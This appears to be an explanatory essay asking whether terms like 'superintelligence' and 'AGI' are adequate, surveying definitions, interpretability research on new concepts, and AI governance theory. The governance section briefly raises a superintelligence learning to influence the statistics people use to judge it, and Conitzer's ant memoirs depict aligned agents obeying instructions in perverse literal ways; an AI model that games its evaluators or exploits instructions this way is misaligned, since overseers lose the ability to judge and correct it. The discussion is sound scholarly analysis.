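# Is our vocabulary adequate for discussing superintelligence?

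## What is superintelligence, and what would an adequate vocabulary do?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because chess is all it can do. Researchers, companies and lawmakers use the word, along with related terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "frontier model", when they argue about where AI is heading and what governments should do about it. Many people on different sides of that argument are unhappy with the terms. Some find them too vague to write into a statute, others think they mislead the public, and a few doubt that any human concept fits superintelligence. Judging these complaints requires knowing what the terms mean and what a good vocabulary should do.

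### From "ultraintelligent machine" to "superintelligence"

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea of superintelligence back at least to that remark and to the mathematician I. J. Good, who gave the first careful definition. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

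Good argued from that wording that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses every person at all such activities could design a better machine than any engineer could. The better machine could then design one better still. The argument relies heavily on the definition, which includes skill at machine design because it covers *all* intellectual activities. A machine that was brilliant at everything except engineering would not count as ultraintelligent, and it would not set off an explosion.

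The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, including the condition that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create "superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, but also from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from people merging closely with their machines, or from biologists improving the human brain. He never specified how far above human level an intelligence had to be, but he distinguished two kinds. "Weak superhumanity" was a mind like ours running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" was something more, which he admitted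 he could not describe precisely. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from scientific creativity to social skills. He left open whether it is conscious and what it is made of (a digital computer, a network, cultured brain tissue). He excluded companies and the scientific community. He argued that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

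Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term twice. Under the first, tentative definition, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chapter later, the term covers any intellect that can "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in a large number of very general fields of thought. The book also sets a much higher bar, "strong superintelligence", for a system vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. Vinge uses "strong" for a different quality of mind, so the word has at least two meanings in this literature.

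| Definition | How much better? | At what? | Better than whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far" | all intellectual activities | any one person |
| Vinge, 1993 | no margin given | no list given | humans in general |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much" | practically every field | the best human brains |
| Bostrom's book, first wording | "greatly" | virtually all domains of interest | humans in general |
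| Bostrom's book, second wording | "greatly" | many very general domains | the best current human minds |
| Bostrom's book, "strong" form | "vastly" | overall capability | all of humanity combined |

The last column probably makes the largest difference in practice. A machine could outperform every individual scientist and still be outperformed by a national research system that employs a hundred thousand of them. The comparison also depends on what tools and information the humans may use. Bostrom's baseline for an ordinary adult included the information sources and technical aids available in 2014. Without a fixed date, the baseline would rise as people acquired better tools, which now include AI.

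The definitions are also loose in scope. Good's "all", read literally, sets an impossible standard, since no machine can do better than draw against a careful player at noughts and crosses. "Practically every" and "virtually all" allow for such cases but do not specify which exceptions are acceptable. They leave open whether a system that surpasses every physicist but cannot manage a committee counts as superintelligent. This matters in practice because AI systems tend to be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, a pattern often called jaggedness. Bostrom reserved qualified phrases, such as "engineering superintelligence", for systems that excel in a single field.

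Nobody in this line gave a figure for how much better. Wilks, a critic of the book, notes that Bostrom conceded his definition was vague. The vagueness mattered little for Bostrom's purposes, because he wanted to reason about systems far past any plausible boundary, and one can do that without saying where the boundary lies. But an official who has to license one system and forbid another needs to know where it lies.

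### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom tried to reduce the vagueness by splitting the idea into three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster than the original, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

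A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today. Bostrom imagined a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's rank, that planet would have 700,000 of them working at the same time.

A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter qualitatively. The best available comparison is between people and chimpanzees. No number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, would prove a theorem in geometry, and a quality superintelligence would surpass us in roughly the way we surpass them.

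*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The guide adds that the collective form seems different from the other two, because gathering many minds looks like a means of becoming faster or better rather than a separate way of being intelligent. The collective form also fits poorly with Bostrom's earlier writing. In 1998 he declined to call the scientific community a superintelligence, partly because it could not hold a conversation. The crowded planet could not hold one either, yet in 2014 he counts it as a collective superintelligence.

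Wilks objects that speed cannot be sufficient, since fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks them intelligent. This does not quite meet Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to do everything a human intellect can do, as well as be faster. Wilks has a stronger objection to Bostrom's further claim that any one form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology for the others. He points out that AI improved because of better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, not faster processors alone. Bostrom could answer that a fast enough mind would use its extra time to find the better theories. Whether it would find them is an empirical question that the word "superintelligence" cannot settle. But two people who use the word, one picturing a very quick colleague and the other a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond apes, may well disagree about whether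 human supervisors could keep up.

### The neighbouring terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review for policy researchers, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Four of those terms often appear alongside "superintelligence".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and writers often use the term interchangeably with "human-level AI" and "strong AI". In the simplest account, superintelligence is a higher level than AGI on the same scale, though experts now disagree about where either begins. A single scale fits uneven capabilities imperfectly, because a system can be superhuman in several fields before it is human-level in all of them.

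Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect on society, without any comparison to human minds. A fairly narrow system that remade medicine or manufacturing might therefore be transformative without being superintelligent, while a superintelligence that its makers kept switched off would not be transformative.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. This process drives Good's explosion, but his argument didn't consider that each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Bostrom included this difficulty in an equation, dI/dt = O/R, where the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the effort and skill that go into improving it (O), divided by how hard it is to improve (R, which he called recalcitrance). Suppose the system does the work itself, so that O rises in proportion to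 I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if R stays constant, but only linearly, without an explosion, if R also rises in proportion to I. Wilks dismisses the equation as "decorative rather than quantitative", and none of its three quantities has an agreed unit. It is still useful for showing that believers and doubters disagree about how R behaves.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The phrase was central to the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, and laws often identify such models by the computing power used to train them. Unlike the other terms, it is relative to a date, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing if a competitor releases a better one.

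### Four tests

A word can serve one purpose well and another badly. Four tests cover most of what matters in a vocabulary for superintelligence.

*Expressibility* depends on whether the concepts needed to state the matter exist. When they don't, a speaker has something to say, or suspects there is something to say, but no combination of available words can express it.

A word has *shared reference* when different speakers apply it to the same systems. Two researchers can each have a clear idea of AGI and still misunderstand each other if only one of them would apply the term to a system already on sale.

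A word has *applicability* if an official or a court could decide whether a given system falls under it. The decision has to be based on evidence that someone can obtain, and it has to survive a challenge from a company with good lawyers.

*Comprehension* means that the word gives listeners roughly correct expectations about what such a system could do and what might follow. They don't need to be able to define the word.

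"Poison" shows how the results can diverge. Expressibility is no problem, since English has a word for the concept. Comprehension is excellent, because a child who sees the word on a bottle correctly expects the contents to be harmful to drink. Shared reference is strong for arsenic and weaker for alcohol and caffeine. But the word alone is almost useless as a legal category. Enough table salt will kill a person, while doctors use minute doses of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, as a treatment. An inspector who had only the word "poison" to go by could not tell which shops were breaking the law, so legislators add lists of substances or limits on quantity. Toxicologists have a more exact measure, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, which an inspector can use but most people reading a label would not understand.

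Lawyers make similar demands of legal definitions. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's criteria for a good one, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that developers should be able to tell whether a definition covers a model before they release it, and ideally before they build it. Most of these criteria are parts of applicability, while "understandable" is part of comprehension. The two are also linked in court, because judges in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning and may not apply an expert definition that never reached the public.

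A term can also do fairly well on these tests and still be a poor choice for its job. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", a familiar phrase that experts could apply. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without putting them in orbit, which the treaty's wording did not cover. American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s had the opposite fault of covering too much. They began with an exact threshold that anyone could check, 195 million theoretical operations per second, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

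The complaint that "we lack the words" for superintelligence can therefore mean failure on any of the four tests, and the people who make it often do not say which. A philosopher may mean that human concepts cannot describe a mind far above ours. A researcher may mean that colleagues use one word for different machines. A judge may mean that no available evidence would settle a case. A science teacher may mean that pupils hear the word and think of a film, or of software that answers tax questions, now that US federal agencies have instructions to call all AI "Super Intelligence". An agreed definition might satisfy the researcher, but the judge would also need a measurement, and neither would help the philosopher if we lack the concept.

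## Are there things about superintelligence that existing concepts cannot express?

In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said at a summit on AI and biotechnology that there was "no language for what happens with the arrival of this". The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he chairs, co-hosted the summit and released the recording as a podcast episode, *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025). Futurism's *People do not understand what happens when you have intelligence* reported the remark, and a longer transcript, *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, shows what he meant by "this".

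Schmidt had been describing a forecast he calls the "San Francisco Consensus" because its believers live in that city. It begins with AI replacing most programmers within a year. AI systems also write a growing share of the code at the companies that build them (10 to 20 per cent at the time, by his account), which he equated with recursive self-improvement. AGI follows within three to five years, and within six years there are computers "smarter than the sum of humans". "This" refers to that whole path, especially its end.

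Schmidt had just described in plain words the thing he said there was no language for. He then turned to preparation, saying that events were outrunning society, democracy and the law, which was also why he thought AI was under-hyped. Three months later, in an interview that appears in The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), he said more specifically that "we don't even have the language" for the problems of deterrence and proliferation that powerful models raise. Yet he already had a proposal, a form of deterrence called "Mutual AI Malfunction", which echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. He seems to mean that the policy debate is immature. But in the same interview he spoke of what a superintelligence could do "that we ourselves cannot imagine", and if he meant that literally, improving the debate would not help.

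### A missing word, a missing concept, an unreachable concept

People who say there is no language for something may mean that a *word is missing*. They have the concept but no short name for it. Before anyone coined "doomscrolling", people could describe reading bad news on a phone for hours, but they needed a whole sentence to do it.

It can also mean that a *concept is missing*, although people could form it. A medieval physician had no concept of a bacterium, and a one-sentence definition would not have given him one. He would have needed a microscope, some experiments and probably several years. Later physicians acquired the concept with brains no different from his.

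The most radical reading is that the concept is *unreachable*, meaning that no amount of teaching would enable a human to form it. Bostrom's chimpanzees are in this position with geometry.

The three claims need different evidence. Anyone can show that a word is missing by describing the thing at length. Showing that a concept is missing is harder, because the proof usually comes only after somebody has formed the concept. Nobody can give an example of an unreachable concept, since anyone who could explain one would already have reached it. People who believe in them have to argue from analogy or from general facts about minds.

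### New words for what machines know

The best-developed case for new vocabulary comes from *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, all at Google DeepMind. They start from the premise that people and machines share some concepts but that each also has concepts the other lacks. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled expert players. The program may have been responding to a general pattern that no human player had noticed. Hewitt and colleagues think familiar labels hide such differences. When researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to assume that the machine's category matches ours, whereas a newly coined word would remind people to check.

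Their method adds such words to a language model, which represents every word as a long list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers give each new word its own embedding, *E*, and write prompts that contain the word. Each prompt *x* comes with a response *y*⁺ that displays the intended concept and a response *y*⁻ that does not. Training adjusts only *E*, minimising the average of a loss *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻), until the word reliably produces responses like *y*⁺ rather than *y*⁻. Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

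Researchers tried three new words on Gemma, one of Google's open models. The first stood for obeying a length requirement. Gemma never met the requirement on the test questions when asked in plain English for answers of several hundred words, but it did so much more often with the new word. The second stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that even a hundred guesses had about a 20 per cent chance of including the right answer. Ten random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were more varied and much more likely to include the right answer.

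Those two words conveyed human concepts to the machine, and only the third conveyed a machine concept to humans. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of answer differed modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. Plain English can easily describe this concept as a taste for rich, helpful answers and a low opinion of refusals.

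Hewitt and colleagues more or less accept this, granting that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, though it could be long and cumbersome. They argue for new words because convenience affects how well people can think. Someone who had to define "house" at every mention would struggle to think about houses, and would never arrive at "houseboat". This is a good argument that words are missing, but it doesn't show that any concept is beyond description.

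Their later experiments support the same conclusion. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and brevity. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the target. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and used its English description in the prompt instead of the word. The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. The exception was frequent use of the word "like", for which the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap, compared with 103 per cent for the new word. But this was the model's failure to describe the concept, which the researchers could state in five words.

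The exception concerned a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. The model offered "lack" as one of its synonyms. To a human reader, "give me a lack answer" is close to nonsense, but the phrase cut Gemma's replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16. It also worked on a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The same English word can evidently mean different things to people and machines, and the difference would be easy to miss in a conversation that seemed to be going well.

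Chess provides better evidence of a concept that people lacked. AlphaZero, a computer program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only those that carried information absent from human games and helped another AI learn from examples. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders. The grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

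In one position, White's queen and rooks are attacking an exposed black king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which relieves the pressure on the king but is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers struggled to name this idea. Their best attempt was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters still learned from examples. So people can learn a new concept before it has a good name, and the lack of a name does not show that they can't understand it.

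*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another AI could not learn, and they taught the rest to four of the best players alive. Nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's concepts an ordinary club player could learn, or whether some would be too hard even for those four. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network contains many human chess concepts even though it never saw a human game. Where people and machines work on the same problem, their concepts may overlap more than Hewitt and colleagues' premise suggests.

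### Instructions from ants

Chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a superintelligence acting in the world at large rather than in a game, and asks whether we could give it sensible instructions even if it were willing to obey.

His argument begins with what people usually want from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as we intend. We want to specify what matters in our own terms, and so keep some control over what happens. But if a superintelligence stood to us roughly as we stand to ants, it would have options that we could not have dreamed of and that our concepts fit awkwardly at best. Instructions that confined it to actions we understand would lose us most of the help it could give. If we instead left it free to use the other options, we could not say in advance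 which of them we would welcome.

No human can describe an option that humans cannot conceive, so Conitzer reverses the roles. He writes seven short memoirs by imaginary people whom ants have somehow aligned with their own wishes. In several of them, the people work under tight limits. They build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they have never studied disease and can do nothing when one arrives. In other versions they are allowed to study disease but not to act on what they learn, or they are only allowed to pass on information, which is useless because nobody can explain infection to an ant. In one, they are allowed to take only the kinds of action that ants recognise. They can steer sick ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug, and the colonies collapse.

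Looser limits fail in stranger ways. People who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up vast anteater farms, then release the animals beside ant colonies in order to kill them. People who treat the anthill as sacred colonise the galaxy to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth in unaltered hills. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel near the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

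The memoirs illustrate the problem vividly, but their analogy between ants and people assumes a lot. Ants cannot learn from explanations, whereas people have language, writing and schools, and have repeatedly acquired concepts their ancestors lacked, such as infection. Conitzer thinks it fairly plausible that human understanding can keep growing in this way, perhaps with help from AI. But he sees no reason to be confident that it can reach everything important, and he suggests quantum physics as a sign of a limit, since a century of work has not given anyone a good intuitive grasp of it. This example seems weak, because even if physicists cannot picture what happens to an electron, they can calculate its behaviour to many decimal places and design transistors accordingly, while ants have nothing comparable for fungal disease.

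Much of his conclusion doesn't depend on unreachable concepts, because instructions have to be written before the actions they govern. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because it depends on facts nobody had yet discovered. Those facts are within human reach, since refrigeration engineers now learn them in college. But an eleventh-century list of permitted ways to cool a house would have left out the air conditioner, and a list of forbidden side effects would have left out damage to the ozone layer. If a superintelligence worked quickly, we could be in the same position even if, unlike ants, we were able to learn the concepts it used.

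Conitzer also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest machine in mind, such as one that is far ahead of us in engineering but ordinary in other areas. He acknowledges that his argument is much weaker for such a machine.

### Governors whom the governed cannot follow

Political theory raises a related difficulty. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of good government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. This similarity lets citizens follow an official's reasons, notice abuses and object to them. Rost imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public role, such as monitoring treaties. To make the case as favourable as he can, he assumes that the system tries to do its job, its mandate is narrow, human institutions can override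 it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. He then applies six requirements that existing institutions face, and finds that the arrangement fails four of them for structural reasons.

| Requirement | What it demands | Why it fails, according to Rost | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | citizens can follow the reasons for decisions | the reasoning exceeds human comprehension | new political theory |
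| Non-domination | citizens can contest any power that could interfere with them at will | the gap in ability itself gives the system such power | new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | a higher authority does only what lower ones cannot | the system does nearly everything better, so its remit keeps growing | enforceable limits on its mandate |
| Institutional resilience | government still works if the institution breaks down | too much depends on one system | several systems that check one another |

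The other two requirements are accountability and corrigibility (people's ability to correct the system or shut it down). Rost thinks both depend largely on technical progress.

Legitimacy is the most relevant of the four to the question of concepts. Rost takes the requirement from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens cannot accept reasons they cannot understand. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is *opaque*, meaning that nobody has the tools to inspect it, from reasoning that is *incomprehensible*, meaning that people could inspect every step and still not follow. Only incomprehensibility is a structural failure, because better tools would solve opacity. Rost expects this failure because he thinks a system confined to reasoning that people can follow would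 lose the advantage that made it worth consulting.

This last step is doubtful, because finding an answer is often much harder than understanding it. The grandmasters had not found AlphaZero's queen retreat, but they could appreciate the plan once they saw it. A superintelligent adviser might likewise discover a tax reform that no economist would have thought of, then justify it in terms an economist could check. Rost would be right about decisions that rest on weighing millions of small considerations, none of them decisive, because any summary short enough to read would misrepresent the real grounds. Both kinds of decision probably exist, and only the second would lack legitimacy.

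Critics might also object that the result is circular, because a ruler defined as too clever to understand will fail a test of being understood. Rost replies that his framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, for example, while a secret algorithm that American judges consulted in sentencing does badly on legitimacy. These results show that the framework isn't rigged against every powerful body, but the claim that superintelligent reasoning would be incomprehensible remains an assumption.

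Rost's conclusion is also more moderate than it first appears. He says that no one has yet worked out what legitimate authority would mean under such a gap in ability, because no one had reason to. He does not rule out that someone could. The field lacks this concept, but it has formed new ones before.

### Firms, effects and chess players

An obvious reply is that people already live with agents that outperform any individual, and have plenty of words for dealing with them. No person could build an airliner or run a national pension system alone, but firms and states do, and lawyers speak comfortably of their duties, liabilities and intentions. Markets process more information than any trader, and economists have a large technical vocabulary for describing how markets behave.

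This reply works well for some forms of superintelligence. A very large team of humanlike AI systems would resemble a company, and terms such as "mandate", "audit" and "conflict of interest" would carry over fairly easily. The reply works less well for a mind of a different quality. Firms and states consist of people, so someone can understand and explain each part of most things they do, and outsiders can check the results. In Rost's account, a central bank publishes its reasoning, answers to a legislature, and can lose its leaders. Each of these three checks can make up for weakness in another, because legislators with a few economists on their staff can judge how the bank is doing. If legislators could no longer judge this, all three checks would weaken at once. They would still have adequate vocabulary, but they could not tell when the words applied.

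People can also describe what a system does without describing the mind behind it, just as villagers can have a word for "flood" without a theory of rainfall. Many of the outcomes that worry people about superintelligence can be described this way, including unemployment, surveillance, war and the loss of elected government. Schmidt's remark was about "what happens", and much of what might happen is easy to state. If Conitzer's ants could speak, they could ask for fewer ant deaths, and that request would cover the antifungal drug without mentioning it.

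Describing effects has two limits. First, people can request or forbid only effects they have thought of, and no ant would think to request or forbid travel at near the speed of light. Second, people may be unable to judge the effects. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route for AI, but points out that a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It might also learn to influence the statistics people use to judge it.

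The reply from chess is about prediction. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To write out a superhuman character's plans, an author would have to think of them. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. But its programmers could predict the result of a game better than the moves, because they knew it was built to win and could expect it to beat most opponents.

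A thought experiment shows that this is more than a figure of speech. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second machine, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue plays a surprising move, the observer infers that the move has some advantage the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue looks like a blunder. Chess ratings quantify expectations about results. In the Elo system, as *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* sets out, a player rated 200 points above the opposition should score about 75 per cent, and the calculation uses no information about either player's moves.

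The chess reply shows that we can say something about a mind that surpasses ours. But it depends on knowing what the stronger player wants and having a word for it, which in chess is "win". Outside chess, people may not know a system's goals, or may be able to say only that it will probably get its way. Yudkowsky adds that a novice cannot predict a chess program's moves but knows it won't knock the board over, whereas a superintelligence in the wider world is not confined to a board. According to LessWrong, some inference is still possible. Someone who found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables could tell that it was designed to move power around efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. That knowledge would be of limited use, however, to an official deciding whether to switch the machine on.

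### Which claim survives

The best-supported claim is that people lack some concepts but could form them. AlphaZero provides a documented example, and political theorists have not yet said what legitimate rule would mean if citizens could not follow their rulers' reasoning. People also lack some words, but that is a smaller problem because they can use a long description until someone coins a term.

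Some concepts may be beyond human reach. Evolution shaped our brains for a fairly narrow range of problems, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they could grasp everything worth knowing. This is a reason to suspect that such concepts exist, but it isn't evidence about any particular case, and the comparison with ants adds little to it. The claim also concerns brains as they are now. Conitzer sets aside the possibility that people will enhance their minds or merge with machines, two of the ways Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arrive.

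Even if some concepts are beyond our reach, we can say so in ordinary English. "This system may have options that no human could understand" is a clear sentence, and a legislature that accepted this could ban such systems or require that people be able to undo whatever the systems do. Our vocabulary is therefore adequate for stating the general problem, but not for describing specific options and harms that nobody has yet conceived. How much this matters depends on timing. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas at leisure, years after it had mastered the game, and nothing was at stake while they learned. Anyone who hopes to instruct a superintelligence would need at least some of the new concepts before it acts.

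## Do experts mean the same thing by the word?

Most definitions of superintelligence place it some margin above human ability, so people who disagree about what counts as human level will also disagree about what counts as far above it. They have disagreed about human level for as long as the phrase "artificial general intelligence" has existed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to two separate inventions. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could take over any work that needs human intelligence. Four years later Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested it as a book title without having seen Gubrud's paper. The book applied it to systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. This definition set no human standard,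 and it required self-understanding, which Gubrud hadn't mentioned.

The range of definitions has not narrowed since. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample of them, including one that requires AGI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so some people set a higher bar for AGI than others set for the stage after it.

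### Four things to measure

The best-known attempt to standardize the terms is Levels of AGI, a grid proposed in 2023 by researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris. It rates systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for a general system. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots of the time below all of these, at "Emerging AGI". The Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

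The grid lets people say that a machine is brilliant at one thing without implying anything about its other abilities. But it has only two columns, narrow and general, so a system that could practise law, medicine and accountancy but nothing else would have to share a label with either AlphaGo or a human being. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think generality comes in degrees and propose five of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two.

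In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that equals or beats a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their test measures these abilities instead of tasks, and is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistics on test scores. It covers ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. Each ability divides into smaller ones; mathematics, for example, gives two points each to arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The test items are often simple, such as supplying the missing letter in "do_r", recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day, or planning a trip to three cities around the available flights.

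| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now outdated, but their scores show what the method can detect. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Users could easily miss that gap because a model can process a very long text within a session, which resembles memory until the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions".

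OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economic output, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI*, 2026). This covers bricklaying, which the other two definitions leave out, and excludes anything nobody pays for. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested a similar "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI passed for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust money as a measure because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. That is a good objection to defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once did in a contract, but a weaker one to the charter's definition, because an iPhone doesn't do most kinds of work.

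Eric Schmidt's standard, computers "smarter than the sum of humans", is far higher. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject such a comparison for AGI, which they measure against one educated person rather than everyone's combined knowledge. For superintelligence they adopt Bostrom's first wording, which compares a system with humans in general. Schmidt is one of the paper's 33 authors, so within a year he put his name to one standard in print and used a much stricter one on stage, and apparently no one found the difference odd.

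### What companies gain from their own terms

Fletcher and Khan describe the companies' definitions as political instruments that draw attention to certain abilities and influence what regulators and investors ask to see. OpenAI and Google require AGI to match or beat people at "most" work or tasks, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says the term often means human performance at "all tasks". A company can announce that it has reached AGI years earlier under the first definition than under the second.

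Three technology companies have also promoted terms of their own. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he thought carried too much science fiction and hype. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies that each think faster than a person. This is more concrete than most definitions, and it lets Amodei forecast enormous benefits and dangers without arguing about whether the system has general intelligence. But a machine that outthinks Nobel laureates in most fields would satisfy several definitions of superintelligence, so the milder name makes the forecast sound less extravagant than it is. Anthropic also doesn't consistently avoid "AGI". Its president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that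 some current models may already have reached a kind of AGI, citing Claude's skill at programming.

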